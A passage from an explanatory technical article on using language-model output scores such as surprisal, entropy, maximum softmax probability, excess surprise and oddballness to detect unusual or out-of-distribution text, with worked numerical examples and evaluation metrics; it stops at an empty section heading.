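# Token-level surprise and output entropy as detectors of unusual text in language models

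## How language models assign probabilities, and what counts as unusual text

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Chatbots write by using these probabilities to pick one token at a time. The same probabilities can measure how well the model predicts text that somebody else wrote. If the model gave a token in that text a probability of one in a million, the text may be unlike anything in the training data.

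Researchers use a language model's next-token probabilities to flag unusual text, such as garbled input or a subject on which the model's answers are likely to be poor. Three scores are the standard baselines. Surprisal, also called surprise or token loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Predictive entropy is the average surprisal expected if the next token were drawn from the model's own probabilities. The third score is one minus the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the largest probability the model gives to any token. All three are output scores, which use only the model's final probabilities. Activation scores use the model's internal vectors instead, and the main dispute in this area is whether they work any better.

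### From a sentence to a distribution

A program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. It would probably cut "The ferry leaves at noon" into one token per word. DeepSeek-V4, a model with public weights, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries (DeepSeek-AI, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4*). The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is the token's first hidden state. In the larger version of DeepSeek-V4, each layer works on vectors of 7,168 numbers.

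Nearly all current language models are transformers, which means a stack of layers that update these hidden states one after another. Each layer has two parts. The attention part combines information from the token's own hidden state and those of earlier tokens; the feed-forward part works on each hidden state alone. Both add their result to what is already there. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update as

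$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. Depth means the position of a layer between input and output. Because the hidden state is a running sum, many papers call it the residual stream activation. The larger DeepSeek-V4 has 61 layers and departs from the simple equation: it carries a stream four times as wide and mixes the four strands between layers. For that model "the hidden state after layer 30" is really four vectors, and anyone computing an activation score has to choose what to do with them.

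After the last layer the model rescales the hidden state (the final normalization) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each vocabulary entry. The product is a list of numbers called logits, one per possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the vocabulary had only three entries, "noon", "six" and "purple", with logits 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities would be roughly 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Raising the logit of "noon" from 3 to 4 would increase its probability to 0.87. Because of the exponential, small differences between logits can produce large differences in probability, so a large probability that looks like confidence may reflect only a small lead in logits.

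The full list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. The hidden state above "at" produces the distribution for the next word, which gives the surprisal of "noon". Because attention excludes later tokens, a single pass through the model produces a distribution at every position, each based only on the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the actual tokens gives the probability of the whole text, by the chain rule that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) takes as its starting point. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum of surprisals. Longer texts nearly always have larger sums, so detectors normally use the mean surprisal or its exponential, perplexity.

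The model normally computes these probabilities once per position, after the final layer. Its intermediate layers produce vectors rather than probability distributions.

### High-loss, out-of-distribution and rare

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes several research fields that developed separately around much the same problem of detecting unusual data. People often use the fields' names interchangeably. For language models, it helps to distinguish three properties.

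High-loss text has high surprisal under a particular model, wherever the text came from, and may not be high-loss under a different model. Out-of-distribution (OOD) text comes from a different source than a stated reference distribution, usually the training data. Rare text comes from the reference distribution but is of a kind that makes up little of it, as knitting patterns might in a web crawl.

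Ordinary text can have high loss. Suppose a business letter ends with a phone number the model has never seen. If the seven digits are random, each has ten equally likely values, so no model can average less than ln 10, or 2.3 nats (the unit of surprisal under natural logarithms), per digit, however long it is trained. That comes to about 16 nats for the whole number. *Rho-1* (2024) tracked the loss of about 320,000 held-out tokens during training and found that 11% stayed high throughout. The researchers thought this was likely due to unpredictability in the text itself.

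Unusual text can also be easy to predict. When a string of gibberish is repeated, the model predicts it almost perfectly after a few copies. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in the input of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, and the probability of "A" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They then tested repetition with 1,000 sentences from each of three sources, using OPT and LLaMA models with 125 million to 65 billion parameters. Even the sentences from one source, which were made of random words, went from a probability near zero to one near 1. An earlier experiment by other researchers had found only a weak effect for random tokens, and Yan and colleagues suggest that its much smaller model and training set may explain the difference.

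They attribute the effect to patterns in ordinary text. In a Wikipedia corpus of 5.7 billion tokens, the more often a word had already occurred in a passage, the likelier it was to occur again, so a model that fits its training data well learns to give repeats a higher probability. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) points out that web text also contains a good deal of outright duplication. Repeats therefore lower the score from a detector that averages surprisal. If 20 random tokens have a surprisal of 17 nats each on their first appearance, and the 980 tokens of copies that follow have 0.1 each, the mean over the whole text is 0.44 nats, which would be low even for clean prose.

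*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) reports the loss of GPT-2-large, a 2019 model, at 128 positions in clean text. The original tokens had a mean loss of 4.0. Replacements drawn at random from the vocabulary had a mean loss of 17.4, which makes them easy to detect by surprisal. Replacements that another language model had ranked highly for the same position had a mean loss of only 6.6, so they are much harder to distinguish from the original tokens by loss.

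Rare and OOD text are harder to tell apart than they sound, and the reason is mathematical. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use two bell curves of equal width, one for ordinary data centred on 0 and one for OOD data centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. Consider the points −2 and +2. Their density under the ordinary curve is identical, about 0.054, so a score based on that density cannot separate them. But −2 is some 400 times likelier under the ordinary curve than under the shifted one, while +2 is about 7 times likelier under the shifted one. The point at −2 is merely rare. What decides the matter is the ratio

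$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the density of ordinary data, and a model of ordinary data supplies only the denominator. A language model's surprisal is in the same position. It can be an excellent estimate of how probable a text is and still leave open where the text came from.

### Out of which distribution?

A photograph of an aeroplane is clearly out of distribution (OOD) for a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs. Models trained on much of the web have no such easy cases. DeepSeek-AI trained the larger DeepSeek-V4 on 33 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, long documents and other material, so it is hard to say what would be OOD for it. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls the boundary blurry for this reason. *OODBench* (2026) makes a similar point about models that read both images and text, and adds that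 what is OOD depends on the model and what it learned.

Publishing the training data solves only part of the problem. The Allen Institute for AI released everything it used for its Olmo 3 models, which shows how heavily developers shape a training distribution. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team removed duplicates from 38.7 billion web documents, leaving 9.7 billion. They sorted these into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, then trained many small models on different mixtures to predict which would give the best benchmark results. The chosen mixture heavily favours science and software, and it repeats high-quality documents. In one example curve, the top 5% by quality appear seven times and the bottom 40% do not appear at all.

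A page from that bottom 40% can reasonably be called either in or out of distribution, because it came from the same crawl as the rest but the model never saw it. The answer can also depend on which stage of training is taken as the reference. After this mixture of 5.9 trillion tokens, Olmo 3 was trained on another 100 billion with a very different make-up, much of it synthetic mathematics, question-answering and reasoning text. Searching the released data for an exact string would not settle the question either, since a new sentence from a familiar source is in-distribution even though it appears nowhere in the corpus.

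One solution is to build a model whose reference distribution is small enough to know. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 and therefore almost free of typing errors. They used single characters as tokens, so that a typo could not change how the tokenizer split a word, and then put typos into a chosen percentage of words. For that model, typos are clearly OOD. They also put typos into benchmark questions for Llama 3.1 8B, and its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% with errors in only 5% of the words. Llama's training data surely contained many typos, however, so the altered questions are OOD only in the sense that they differ from clean exam questions.

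The other solution is to name a reference set of text and use it consistently. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) adapts models to one dataset, such as film reviews, and tests whether they can detect examples from another, such as reviews of local businesses. It sorts the dataset pairs into background shift (a change of style or domain) and semantic shift (a change in the content that determines the labels), and mainly recommends that each study state which kind of OOD text it aims to detect. That seems right for large models too, because someone can check whether text is OOD relative to last month's customer queries, but usually can't check whether it is "OOD for the model" without a named reference.

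### From a score to a detector

A score only ranks texts, so a detector also needs a threshold above which it flags a text as unusual. Lowering the threshold catches more unusual texts but causes more false alarms. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of unusual texts that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary texts that it flags. Researchers must specify which texts count as unusual and which as ordinary before either rate is meaningful.

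The most common summary that does not require choosing a threshold is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a random unusual text scores higher than a random ordinary one, so for small samples you can calculate it by counting pairs. If three unusual texts score 9, 6 and 3 and four ordinary ones score 5, 4, 2 and 1, the unusual text scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

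In the example with the two bell curves, a detector that uses the exact ordinary curve and flags points where its density is low has an AUROC of 0.86. Flagging the points furthest to the right gives 0.92, but that requires knowing on which side the OOD data lie. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank OOD examples as more normal than ordinary ones. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, a perplexity detector scored 0.196 on examples with "and true is true" appended five times, because the repetition made them look more normal than the normal text.

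AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody would use, so many papers also report the false-positive rate at 95% detection. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the unusual texts and measure what share of ordinary texts it also flags. Some papers swap the groups, so readers need to check the definition. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of *ordinary* examples pass, then measure what share of OOD examples also pass. The two figures can be very different for the same detector. If 90% of unusual texts score above every ordinary text and the other 10% score below every ordinary text, the AUROC is 0.90. Catching 95% of the unusual texts then means flagging all the ordinary ones, so the false-positive rate is 100%, while the swapped definition gives 10%.

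None of these numbers depends on how common unusual text is, and in practice that matters enormously. Take 100,000 texts of which 1% are unusual, and a detector with 90% detection and 5% false alarms. It flags 900 of the 1,000 unusual texts. It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 ordinary ones. Precision, the share of flagged texts that really are unusual, is therefore 900 out of 5,850, or about 15%. In general, with base rate $b$, detection rate $d$ and false-positive rate $f$,

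$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

The same detector would have a precision of 95% on a test set with equal numbers of ordinary and unusual texts, but less than 2% if one text in a thousand were unusual.

Accuracy is not a useful measure here. The detector in the example is right about 95% of the time, but one that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, warned about this problem and reported the area under the precision-recall curve (roughly, precision averaged over all detection rates) alongside AUROC. When they used MSP to separate product reviews from the film reviews their classifier was trained on, AUROC was 0.95, but the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.60, with product reviews making up 11% of the test examples.

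At a base rate of 1%, lowering the false-alarm rate usually improves precision more than raising the detection rate. In the example, raising detection from 90% to 100% would increase precision only from 15% to 17%. With detection at 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half of the flags to be correct.

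## Surprisal, entropy and maximum probability: formulas and worked examples

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives to vocabulary entry $i$, and $p_x$ the probability of the token $x$ that actually came. The three output scores are then

$$\text{surprisal} = -\ln p_x \qquad\quad \text{entropy} = H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \qquad\quad 1-\text{MSP} = 1-\max_i p_i$$

Surprisal and entropy come from Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) explains before applying them to language models. Entropy is the average surprisal of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. One minus the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the chance that a token drawn from the distribution differs from the most probable one.

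If only four tokens are possible at a position, with probabilities 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, their surprisals are 0.11, 3.00, 3.51 and 3.91 nats. The entropy, which is the probability-weighted average of these surprisals, is 0.43 nats, and one minus MSP is 0.10. Both numbers are low because one token is nearly certain. But if the fourth token appears, its surprisal is 3.91 nats, about nine times the entropy.

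If the four tokens instead have equal probabilities of 0.25, the entropy rises to 1.39 nats and one minus MSP rises to 0.75. Every token then has the same surprisal, 1.39 nats, so none can stand out as more surprising than the others. High entropy means that the next token's surprisal will be high on average.

For a text of $n$ tokens with surprisals $s_1, \dots, s_n$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t\right)$$

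A perplexity of 4 means the same average loss as a choice among four equally likely tokens at every step. The exponential preserves order, so perplexity and mean surprisal rank texts identically and have the same AUROC. However, a few texts that are very hard to predict can dominate an average perplexity. For example, two texts of equal length with mean surprisals of 2 and 6 nats have perplexities of 7 and 403. These average 205, while the two texts joined have a perplexity of 55.

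Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer. Suppose two models both give a text a total surprisal of 300 nats, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. The perplexities are then about 20 and 43, although both models assign the text the same probability.

### Before and after the next token

Entropy and MSP can be computed from the distribution alone, before the next token is known, while surprisal also requires the token. Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2022) used this difference to study reading in *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times*. A word's surprisal can affect readers only after they have seen the word, but uncertainty about the word could affect how much time they set aside for it or whether they skip it. Using probabilities from GPT-2 small, they found that entropy improved predictions of reading times beyond surprisal in three of four datasets.

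A detector can therefore compute the entropy after the last token of a prompt before the model writes any of its answer. In a finished text, it can compute all three scores for every token after the first, but each token's surprisal belongs with the entropy and maximum probability computed at the token before it. In "The ferry leaves at noon", the surprisal of "noon" belongs with the entropy computed at "at", because the entropy computed at "noon" measures uncertainty about the token that follows. Software often returns surprisal and entropy by position, so it is easy to be off by one.

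If the model wrote the text by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, then each token's surprisal is $-\ln \text{MSP}$ and adds no information to MSP. The two scores carry different information only when the model samples its tokens or someone else wrote the text.

When a word spans several tokens, its surprisal is the sum of the tokens' surprisals, by the chain rule. The entropy over whole words is much harder to compute, because it requires a sum over every possible word. Pimentel and colleagues instead used the entropy over tokens, which they show is a lower bound on the entropy over words.

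### Where entropy and maximum probability disagree

Suppose two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each at one position. At another, one token has 0.6 and 400 others have 0.001 each, as might happen where the text is likely to continue with "the" but could also continue with any of several hundred names. Entropy is 0.69 nats at the first position and 3.07 at the second, while one minus MSP is 0.50 at the first and 0.40 at the second. The second position is therefore far more uncertain by entropy but less uncertain by maximum probability.

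MSP and entropy can rank predictions differently because MSP depends only on the largest probability, while entropy also depends on how the rest is spread. If the largest probability is 0.6 and the other 0.4 is all on one token, the entropy is 0.67 nats. If the 0.4 is spread evenly over the rest of a 128,000-token vocabulary, the entropy is 5.38 nats. MSP better predicts whether the top guess will be right, and entropy better predicts how large the surprisal will be on average.

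The two scores are not independent, though, because entropy can never be smaller than $-\ln \text{MSP}$. The proof is short. No token has a probability above the maximum, so every token has a surprisal of at least $-\ln \text{MSP}$. Entropy is a weighted average of these surprisals, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member:

$$H(p) = \sum_i p_i\,(-\ln p_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i p_i\,(-\ln \max_j p_j) = -\ln \text{MSP}$$

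The two sides are equal only if all tokens with nonzero probability are equally likely, as in the four-way tie. A low maximum probability guarantees high entropy, so if no token has a probability above 0.05, the entropy is at least 3.0 nats. But entropy can also be high when one token is likely, as at the position with 400 names, where the entropy is above 3 nats and the maximum probability is 0.6.

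Pimentel and colleagues use a family of measures, the Rényi entropies, that has both scores as members:

$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln\sum_i p_i^{\,\alpha}$$

$H_\alpha$ approaches ordinary entropy as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and $-\ln \text{MSP}$ as $\alpha$ grows without limit. At $\alpha = 0$ it is the logarithm of the number of tokens with non-zero probability. Smaller values of $\alpha$ give more weight to low-probability tokens. For the position with 400 names, $H_0$ is 5.99, $H_{1/2}$ is 5.19, $H_1$ is 3.07 and $H_\infty$ is 0.51. $H_{1/2}$ best predicted reading times, so human readers seem to respond to the number of plausible continuations more than ordinary entropy would suggest. The same value of $\alpha$ may not be best for detecting unusual text.

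The tail also matters when only part of the distribution is available. Some providers return only the most probable tokens, and researchers sometimes keep only those to save computation. Cutting off the tail and rescaling the rest to sum to one either lowers the entropy or leaves it unchanged. Keeping only the top 100 tokens at the position with 400 names lowers its entropy from 3.07 to 1.06.

Softmax discards information too. Logits of 3, 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 13, 12 and 10, so no score computed from the probabilities can distinguish them. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compare detectors for image classifiers in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They note that when there are many classes, the largest logit can be a substantially better score than MSP, which they call the maximum softmax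 response. A language model chooses among far more tokens than any of their classifiers has classes, but this doesn't show whether the advantage carries over.

### Entropy as a forecast of loss

Developers train language models to minimise mean surprisal, which they call the loss. Suppose that the next token really follows a distribution $r$, while the model assigns $p$. The expected loss splits into two parts if one adds and subtracts $\sum_i r_i \ln r_i$:

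$$-\sum_i r_i \ln p_i \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_i r_i \ln r_i}_{\text{true entropy } H(r)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i r_i \ln \frac{r_i}{p_i}}_{\text{divergence } D(r\,\|\,p)}$$

The true entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself, like that of the random phone number, and no model can remove it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from wrong probabilities. It is never negative and is zero only if $p$ equals $r$.

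The model's own entropy, $H(p)$, does not appear anywhere in this equation. It is what the expected loss would be if the tokens came from $p$. So output entropy predicts mean loss only where the model is calibrated, in the sense that

$$-\sum_i r_i \ln p_i \approx H(p)$$

which is the condition that *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) sets for a calibrated language model.

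The earlier examples show that a model's entropy can be far below its expected loss when its probabilities are wrong. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 to four tokens that are actually equally likely, its expected loss is the average of the four surprisals, 2.63 nats. This consists of 1.39 nats of true entropy and 1.24 nats of divergence. The model's entropy is only 0.43 nats, so a detector that relied on it would treat the position as easy.

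If the two distributions are swapped, the model assigns 0.25 to each token and the true probabilities are 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Every token then has a surprisal of 1.39, so the expected loss is 1.39, the same as the model's entropy. Entropy predicts the expected loss exactly even though the model's probabilities are badly wrong. Calibration in this sense is therefore a weaker property than having correct probabilities, because any model that spreads its probability evenly has it.

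Research on how closely real models' entropy matches their loss on human text goes back at least to 2019. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) plotted the entropy of GPT-2 and of an older type of network as they generated text, and found that it rose with every step. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the measurement on four model families, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a programming solution, and compared the entropy of its continuations with its loss on the human-written ones. The loss per token on human text was roughly constant or fell slightly. The entropy of the generated text was higher and kept rising. On Wikipedia passages and stories, the larger models were hardly better than the small ones.

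The climb is less of a problem for detectors. Cao and colleagues attribute it to mistakes that build up as a model continues its own text, but a detector reads text that somebody else wrote, so its errors don't feed back. Their result on instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into one that follows requests, is more relevant. Tuning lowered entropy and raised the loss on human text, and the largest tuned models ended up with entropy that was too low. Entropies taken from a chat model will therefore probably understate the loss.

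Lowering the temperature has a similar effect. The logits are divided by the temperature before the softmax, so values below 1 sharpen the distribution. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 become roughly 0.995, 0.003, 0.001 and 0.0005. The entropy drops from 0.43 to 0.03 nats, while the surprisal of the fourth token rises from 3.91 to 7.62 nats. Output scores are comparable only if they all use the same temperature, normally 1.

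Good training alone does not guarantee calibration either. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* proves an upper bound on the gap between loss and entropy for a text of $T$ tokens with a divergence of $\varepsilon$ per token. The bound contains the factor $\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}$, and once this exceeds 1, the bound is no tighter than the one that holds for any model. With a divergence of 0.01 nats per token, that happens after about 50 tokens. This is a worst case, and typical gaps may be much smaller.

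### Excess surprise

If surprisal is the actual cost of a token and entropy is the expected cost, the natural next step is to subtract one from the other:

$$\text{excess surprise} = -\ln p_x - H(p)$$

Its mean is zero if the model is right, because the mean surprisal is then the entropy by definition. In the first example the excess is −0.32 when the likely token comes, and 2.57, 3.08 or 3.48 when one of the others does. Weighted by their probabilities, these cancel. The typical pattern is many slightly negative values and a few large positive ones. In the uniform example the excess is always zero. If the truth is $r$ and not $p$, the mean excess is

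$$\sum_i (r_i - p_i)(-\ln p_i)$$

which is positive when the tokens to which the model gives little probability come up more often than they should. For the overconfident model above it is 2.63 − 0.43, or 2.20 nats.

*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) measured the excess of surprisal over entropy on human-written text for three tasks, including story writing and summarisation. For each task, the values peaked sharply near zero. This is better evidence for detectors than the entropy of generated text, because it comes from text that people wrote. But the researchers had trained each model on its task, so the results don't show what happens on unfamiliar text, where the divergence adds to the loss but doesn't necessarily add to the entropy.

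Averaged over a long text, excess surprise becomes quite precise. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove that for text sampled from a model, the mean surprisal minus the mean entropy tends to zero as the text grows. The tokens are far from independent, but each token's excess has a mean of zero given everything before it, so the deviations tend to cancel. The size of the remaining fluctuation is

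$$\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sigma_t^2}$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of surprisal at position $t$ under the model's own distribution. For the first example $\sigma$ is 0.97 nats. A thousand such positions would have a $\lambda$ of 0.03, so even a mean excess of 0.1 nats would be conspicuous.

They then tested Llama 3.1 8B on text it had not written. An article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text written by another company's model each had a mean excess several $\lambda$ above zero. Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were several $\lambda$ below zero. On *Alice*, the mean entropy was only 0.11 bits (0.08 nats) per token, and the mean surprisal was even lower. The obvious explanation is that the model had memorised the books. A detector that flags only positive values would therefore miss memorised text.

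I would be careful with the size of the positive gaps, because Mudireddy and colleagues kept only the 100 most probable tokens at each position. If the actual token was not among them, they replaced the last one with it. Cutting off the tail lowers the entropy, but an actual token from the tail still has a high surprisal. Some of the magazine article's excess may therefore come from the truncation.

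Several existing detectors are variations on excess surprise. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, 2026) compares their formulas. Min-K%++ divides the excess at each token by its standard deviation, which turns the 3.48 of the first example into about 3.6 standard deviations. Binoculars uses a ratio instead of a difference and takes the expected surprisal from a second model. For a uniform distribution, the excess and the standard deviation are both zero, so the Min-K%++ score is undefined and an implementation needs a rule for positions where the distribution is nearly uniform.

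Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, add a penalty to surprisal, whereas excess surprise subtracts from it. The penalty is a multiple of the divergence between the model's distribution and an ideal one, which gives 0.9 to the token that occurred and spreads 0.1 over the rest. They intend it to penalise diffuse predictions, but it penalises confident mistakes most. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a distribution that puts everything on a wrong token has a divergence of 14.1 nats, compared with 2.3 nats for a completely flat one.

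### Oddballness

A low probability does not make an event strange. Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz (2024), in *Oddballness*, give the example of a deal in bridge. Any particular deal has a probability of one in 5.36 × 10²⁸, which is a surprisal of 66 nats, and yet some such deal comes up every time. What would be strange is an improbable outcome when another was much more probable. Their score adds up how far the probabilities of other tokens exceed that of the token seen:

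$$\text{oddballness}(x) = \sum_j \max(0,\; p_j - p_x)$$

For the fourth token in the first example, this score is (0.90 − 0.02) + (0.05 − 0.02) + (0.03 − 0.02) = 0.92. It is 0 for every token in the uniform example and for the bridge deal. The most probable token always scores 0, so any token with a probability above one half does too. A token with probability 0 would score 1.

Surprisal and oddballness differ in a sentence such as "I was born in …, a small village". Thousands of names could fill the gap, each with a low probability, so any of them has high surprisal but low oddballness. In "New … City", almost any word except "York" scores high on both.

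| Distribution | Probability of token seen | Surprisal | Entropy | 1 − MSP | Excess surprise | Oddballness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.10 | −0.32 | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 3.48 | 0.92 |
| Four at 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Two at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 400 at 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 3.07 | 0.40 | −2.56 | 0 |
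| 0.6 and 400 at 0.001 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 3.07 | 0.40 | 3.84 | 0.60 |

The last row has the highest surprisal and excess surprise, but its oddballness is well below the second row's. The token had a probability of only 0.001, but 399 others were just as likely. Oddballness adjusts for this more than excess surprise does.

A drawback of oddballness is that it cannot exceed 1. If one token has nearly all the probability, tokens with probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a million both have an oddballness close to 1, while their surprisals are 6.9 and 13.8 nats. This hardly matters for marking suspicious words, but it could matter for an average over a text, where the largest values can have a large effect.

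Graliński and colleagues tested oddballness on grammatical errors in essays by learners of English. They used F0.5, a measure out of 100 that combines precision and recall and gives precision more weight. With GPT-2 XL, oddballness scored 40.5, compared with 38.9 for flagging low-probability tokens. Oddballness did better with all six models they tried, and with Mistral 7B it also did better on Czech, German, Italian and Swedish, with the largest gain on German (from 31.4 to 36.7). The improvement is consistent but modest, and the best system trained specifically on such errors scored 72.9 on the English essays. Learners' errors also differ from unusual text, since a grammatical sentence can be about something the model has never seen.

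### From tokens to a whole text

The formulas so far score individual tokens, but a detector usually has to judge a whole text. Detectors usually average the token scores to correct for length, but Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, found that this can overcorrect. They used a small model's token probabilities to decide which of its answers to hand over to a larger model. When they summed the token scores, they tended to hand over long answers whatever their quality. When they used the mean instead, they tended to hand over short ones.

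The alternatives are to take the maximum surprisal, the mean of some top fraction of tokens, or the highest mean within a sliding window. An invented example shows how they differ. An ordinary text has 200 tokens, of which every tenth has a surprisal of 8 nats and the rest have 1 nat. One variant contains a single rare name at 14 nats, midway between two of the 8-nat tokens. Another has a burst of five consecutive tokens at 14 nats. In the third, the 1-nat tokens all rise to 1.6 nats, as might happen with an unfamiliar style.

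| Text | Mean | Maximum | Top 5% of tokens | Best window of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.70 | 8 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| One rare name | 1.77 | 14 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Burst of five | 2.03 | 14 | 11.0 | 14.0 |
| Slightly harder throughout | 2.24 | 8 | 8.0 | 2.9 |

The mean is highest for the text that is slightly harder throughout, but the maximum and the top fraction cannot distinguish that text from the ordinary one. The maximum gives the rare name and the burst the same score. Only the window clearly separates the burst from everything else, and it does so because it happens to be as long as the burst. With a window of 50 tokens, the burst would score only 3.0. Choosing the best rule therefore requires some idea of what the unusual text looks like.

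Kim and Jeong (2026), in *X-SPUR*, combine several of these rules. Their model is trained only on normal network traffic inside cars, with the fields of data packets as tokens. They divide the traffic into overlapping windows of ten packets and average the highest 3% or 5% of surprisals in each window, which is at most 7 or 12 tokens. They don't average over the whole window because many attacks change only a few fields, and their effect would be diluted. Min-K%, one of the scores Koike and colleagues compare, applies the same top-fraction rule to ordinary text.

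They also found that relying on spikes alone can miss attacks. One attack injects video frames that look valid, so no single window contains much evidence. The detector missed 97% of these cases when it used individual window scores, but only 16% when it averaged the scores over 63 neighbouring windows. For the top-5% score, averaging raised the AUROC over all attacks from 0.976 to 0.991, and adjusting for the normal level of each type of traffic raised it to 0.999. The adjustment uses the distance from the normal level in either direction, so traffic that is unusually easy to predict also triggers an alarm.

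The choice between 3% and 5% is less clear. After all the adjustments, the AUROCs were 0.996 and 0.999, but when Kim and Jeong retrained the model five times, the results ranged from 0.988 to 0.9985. One attack nearly disappeared from the top 3% but remained visible in the top 5%, so they keep both and use whichever is more extreme. Packet fields are far more regular than prose, so neither fraction should be used on ordinary text without testing.

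Maximum surprisal rises with text length. If every position has the probabilities 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the chance that the 0.02 token appears at least once is 18% in 10 tokens and 87% in 100. A threshold set on short texts would therefore flag most long ones. A quantile, such as the surprisal that 10% of tokens exceed, doesn't rise with length in this way, but Gupta and colleagues found no single quantile that worked on all their datasets, so they trained a small model to combine several.

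Mi and colleagues also combined measures with a classifier. It used the mean and maximum over a sentence of surprisal, entropy and two related measures to predict whether a language model would misread an idiom or metaphor. It did better than classifiers that used only mean log-probability, mean MSP or oddballness. For several of the larger models, those simpler classifiers had an F1 (the equal-weight counterpart of F0.5) of zero, meaning they caught no errors at the chosen threshold. But errors were rarer in the larger models, and a score that fails at one threshold can still rank examples usefully. Both approaches need labelled examples, which someone looking for an unknown kind of unusual text doesn't have.

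Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, avoid a trained classifier. They collect token entropies from reference answers and let $F(h)$ be the share of those entropies that are at or below $h$. The score for a new answer is

$$\sqrt{F(\text{mean entropy}) \times F(\text{maximum entropy})}$$

If the mean exceeds 60% of the reference values and the maximum exceeds 98%, the score is 0.77. The first factor responds to a general rise in uncertainty and the second to a single very uncertain token. But the score still depends on length through the maximum. If token entropies are independent draws from the reference distribution, as their analysis assumes, the second factor averages $m/(m+1)$ for an ordinary answer of $m$ tokens. That is 0.83 for 5 tokens and 0.99 for 100, so in a long answer the second factor can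 barely rise above its ordinary value.

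## Low confidence as a sign of unfamiliar text

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) began as a score for classifiers, which choose among a few labels rather than a whole vocabulary of tokens. A sentiment classifier reads a film review and gives one probability to "positive" and another to "negative". The MSP is the larger of the two. If it is only 0.55, the classifier may well be wrong about the review, or the text may not be a film review at all. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP in 2016 as a baseline for detecting both problems. They were worried that classifiers give wrong answers with high confidence.

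### The 2016 baseline

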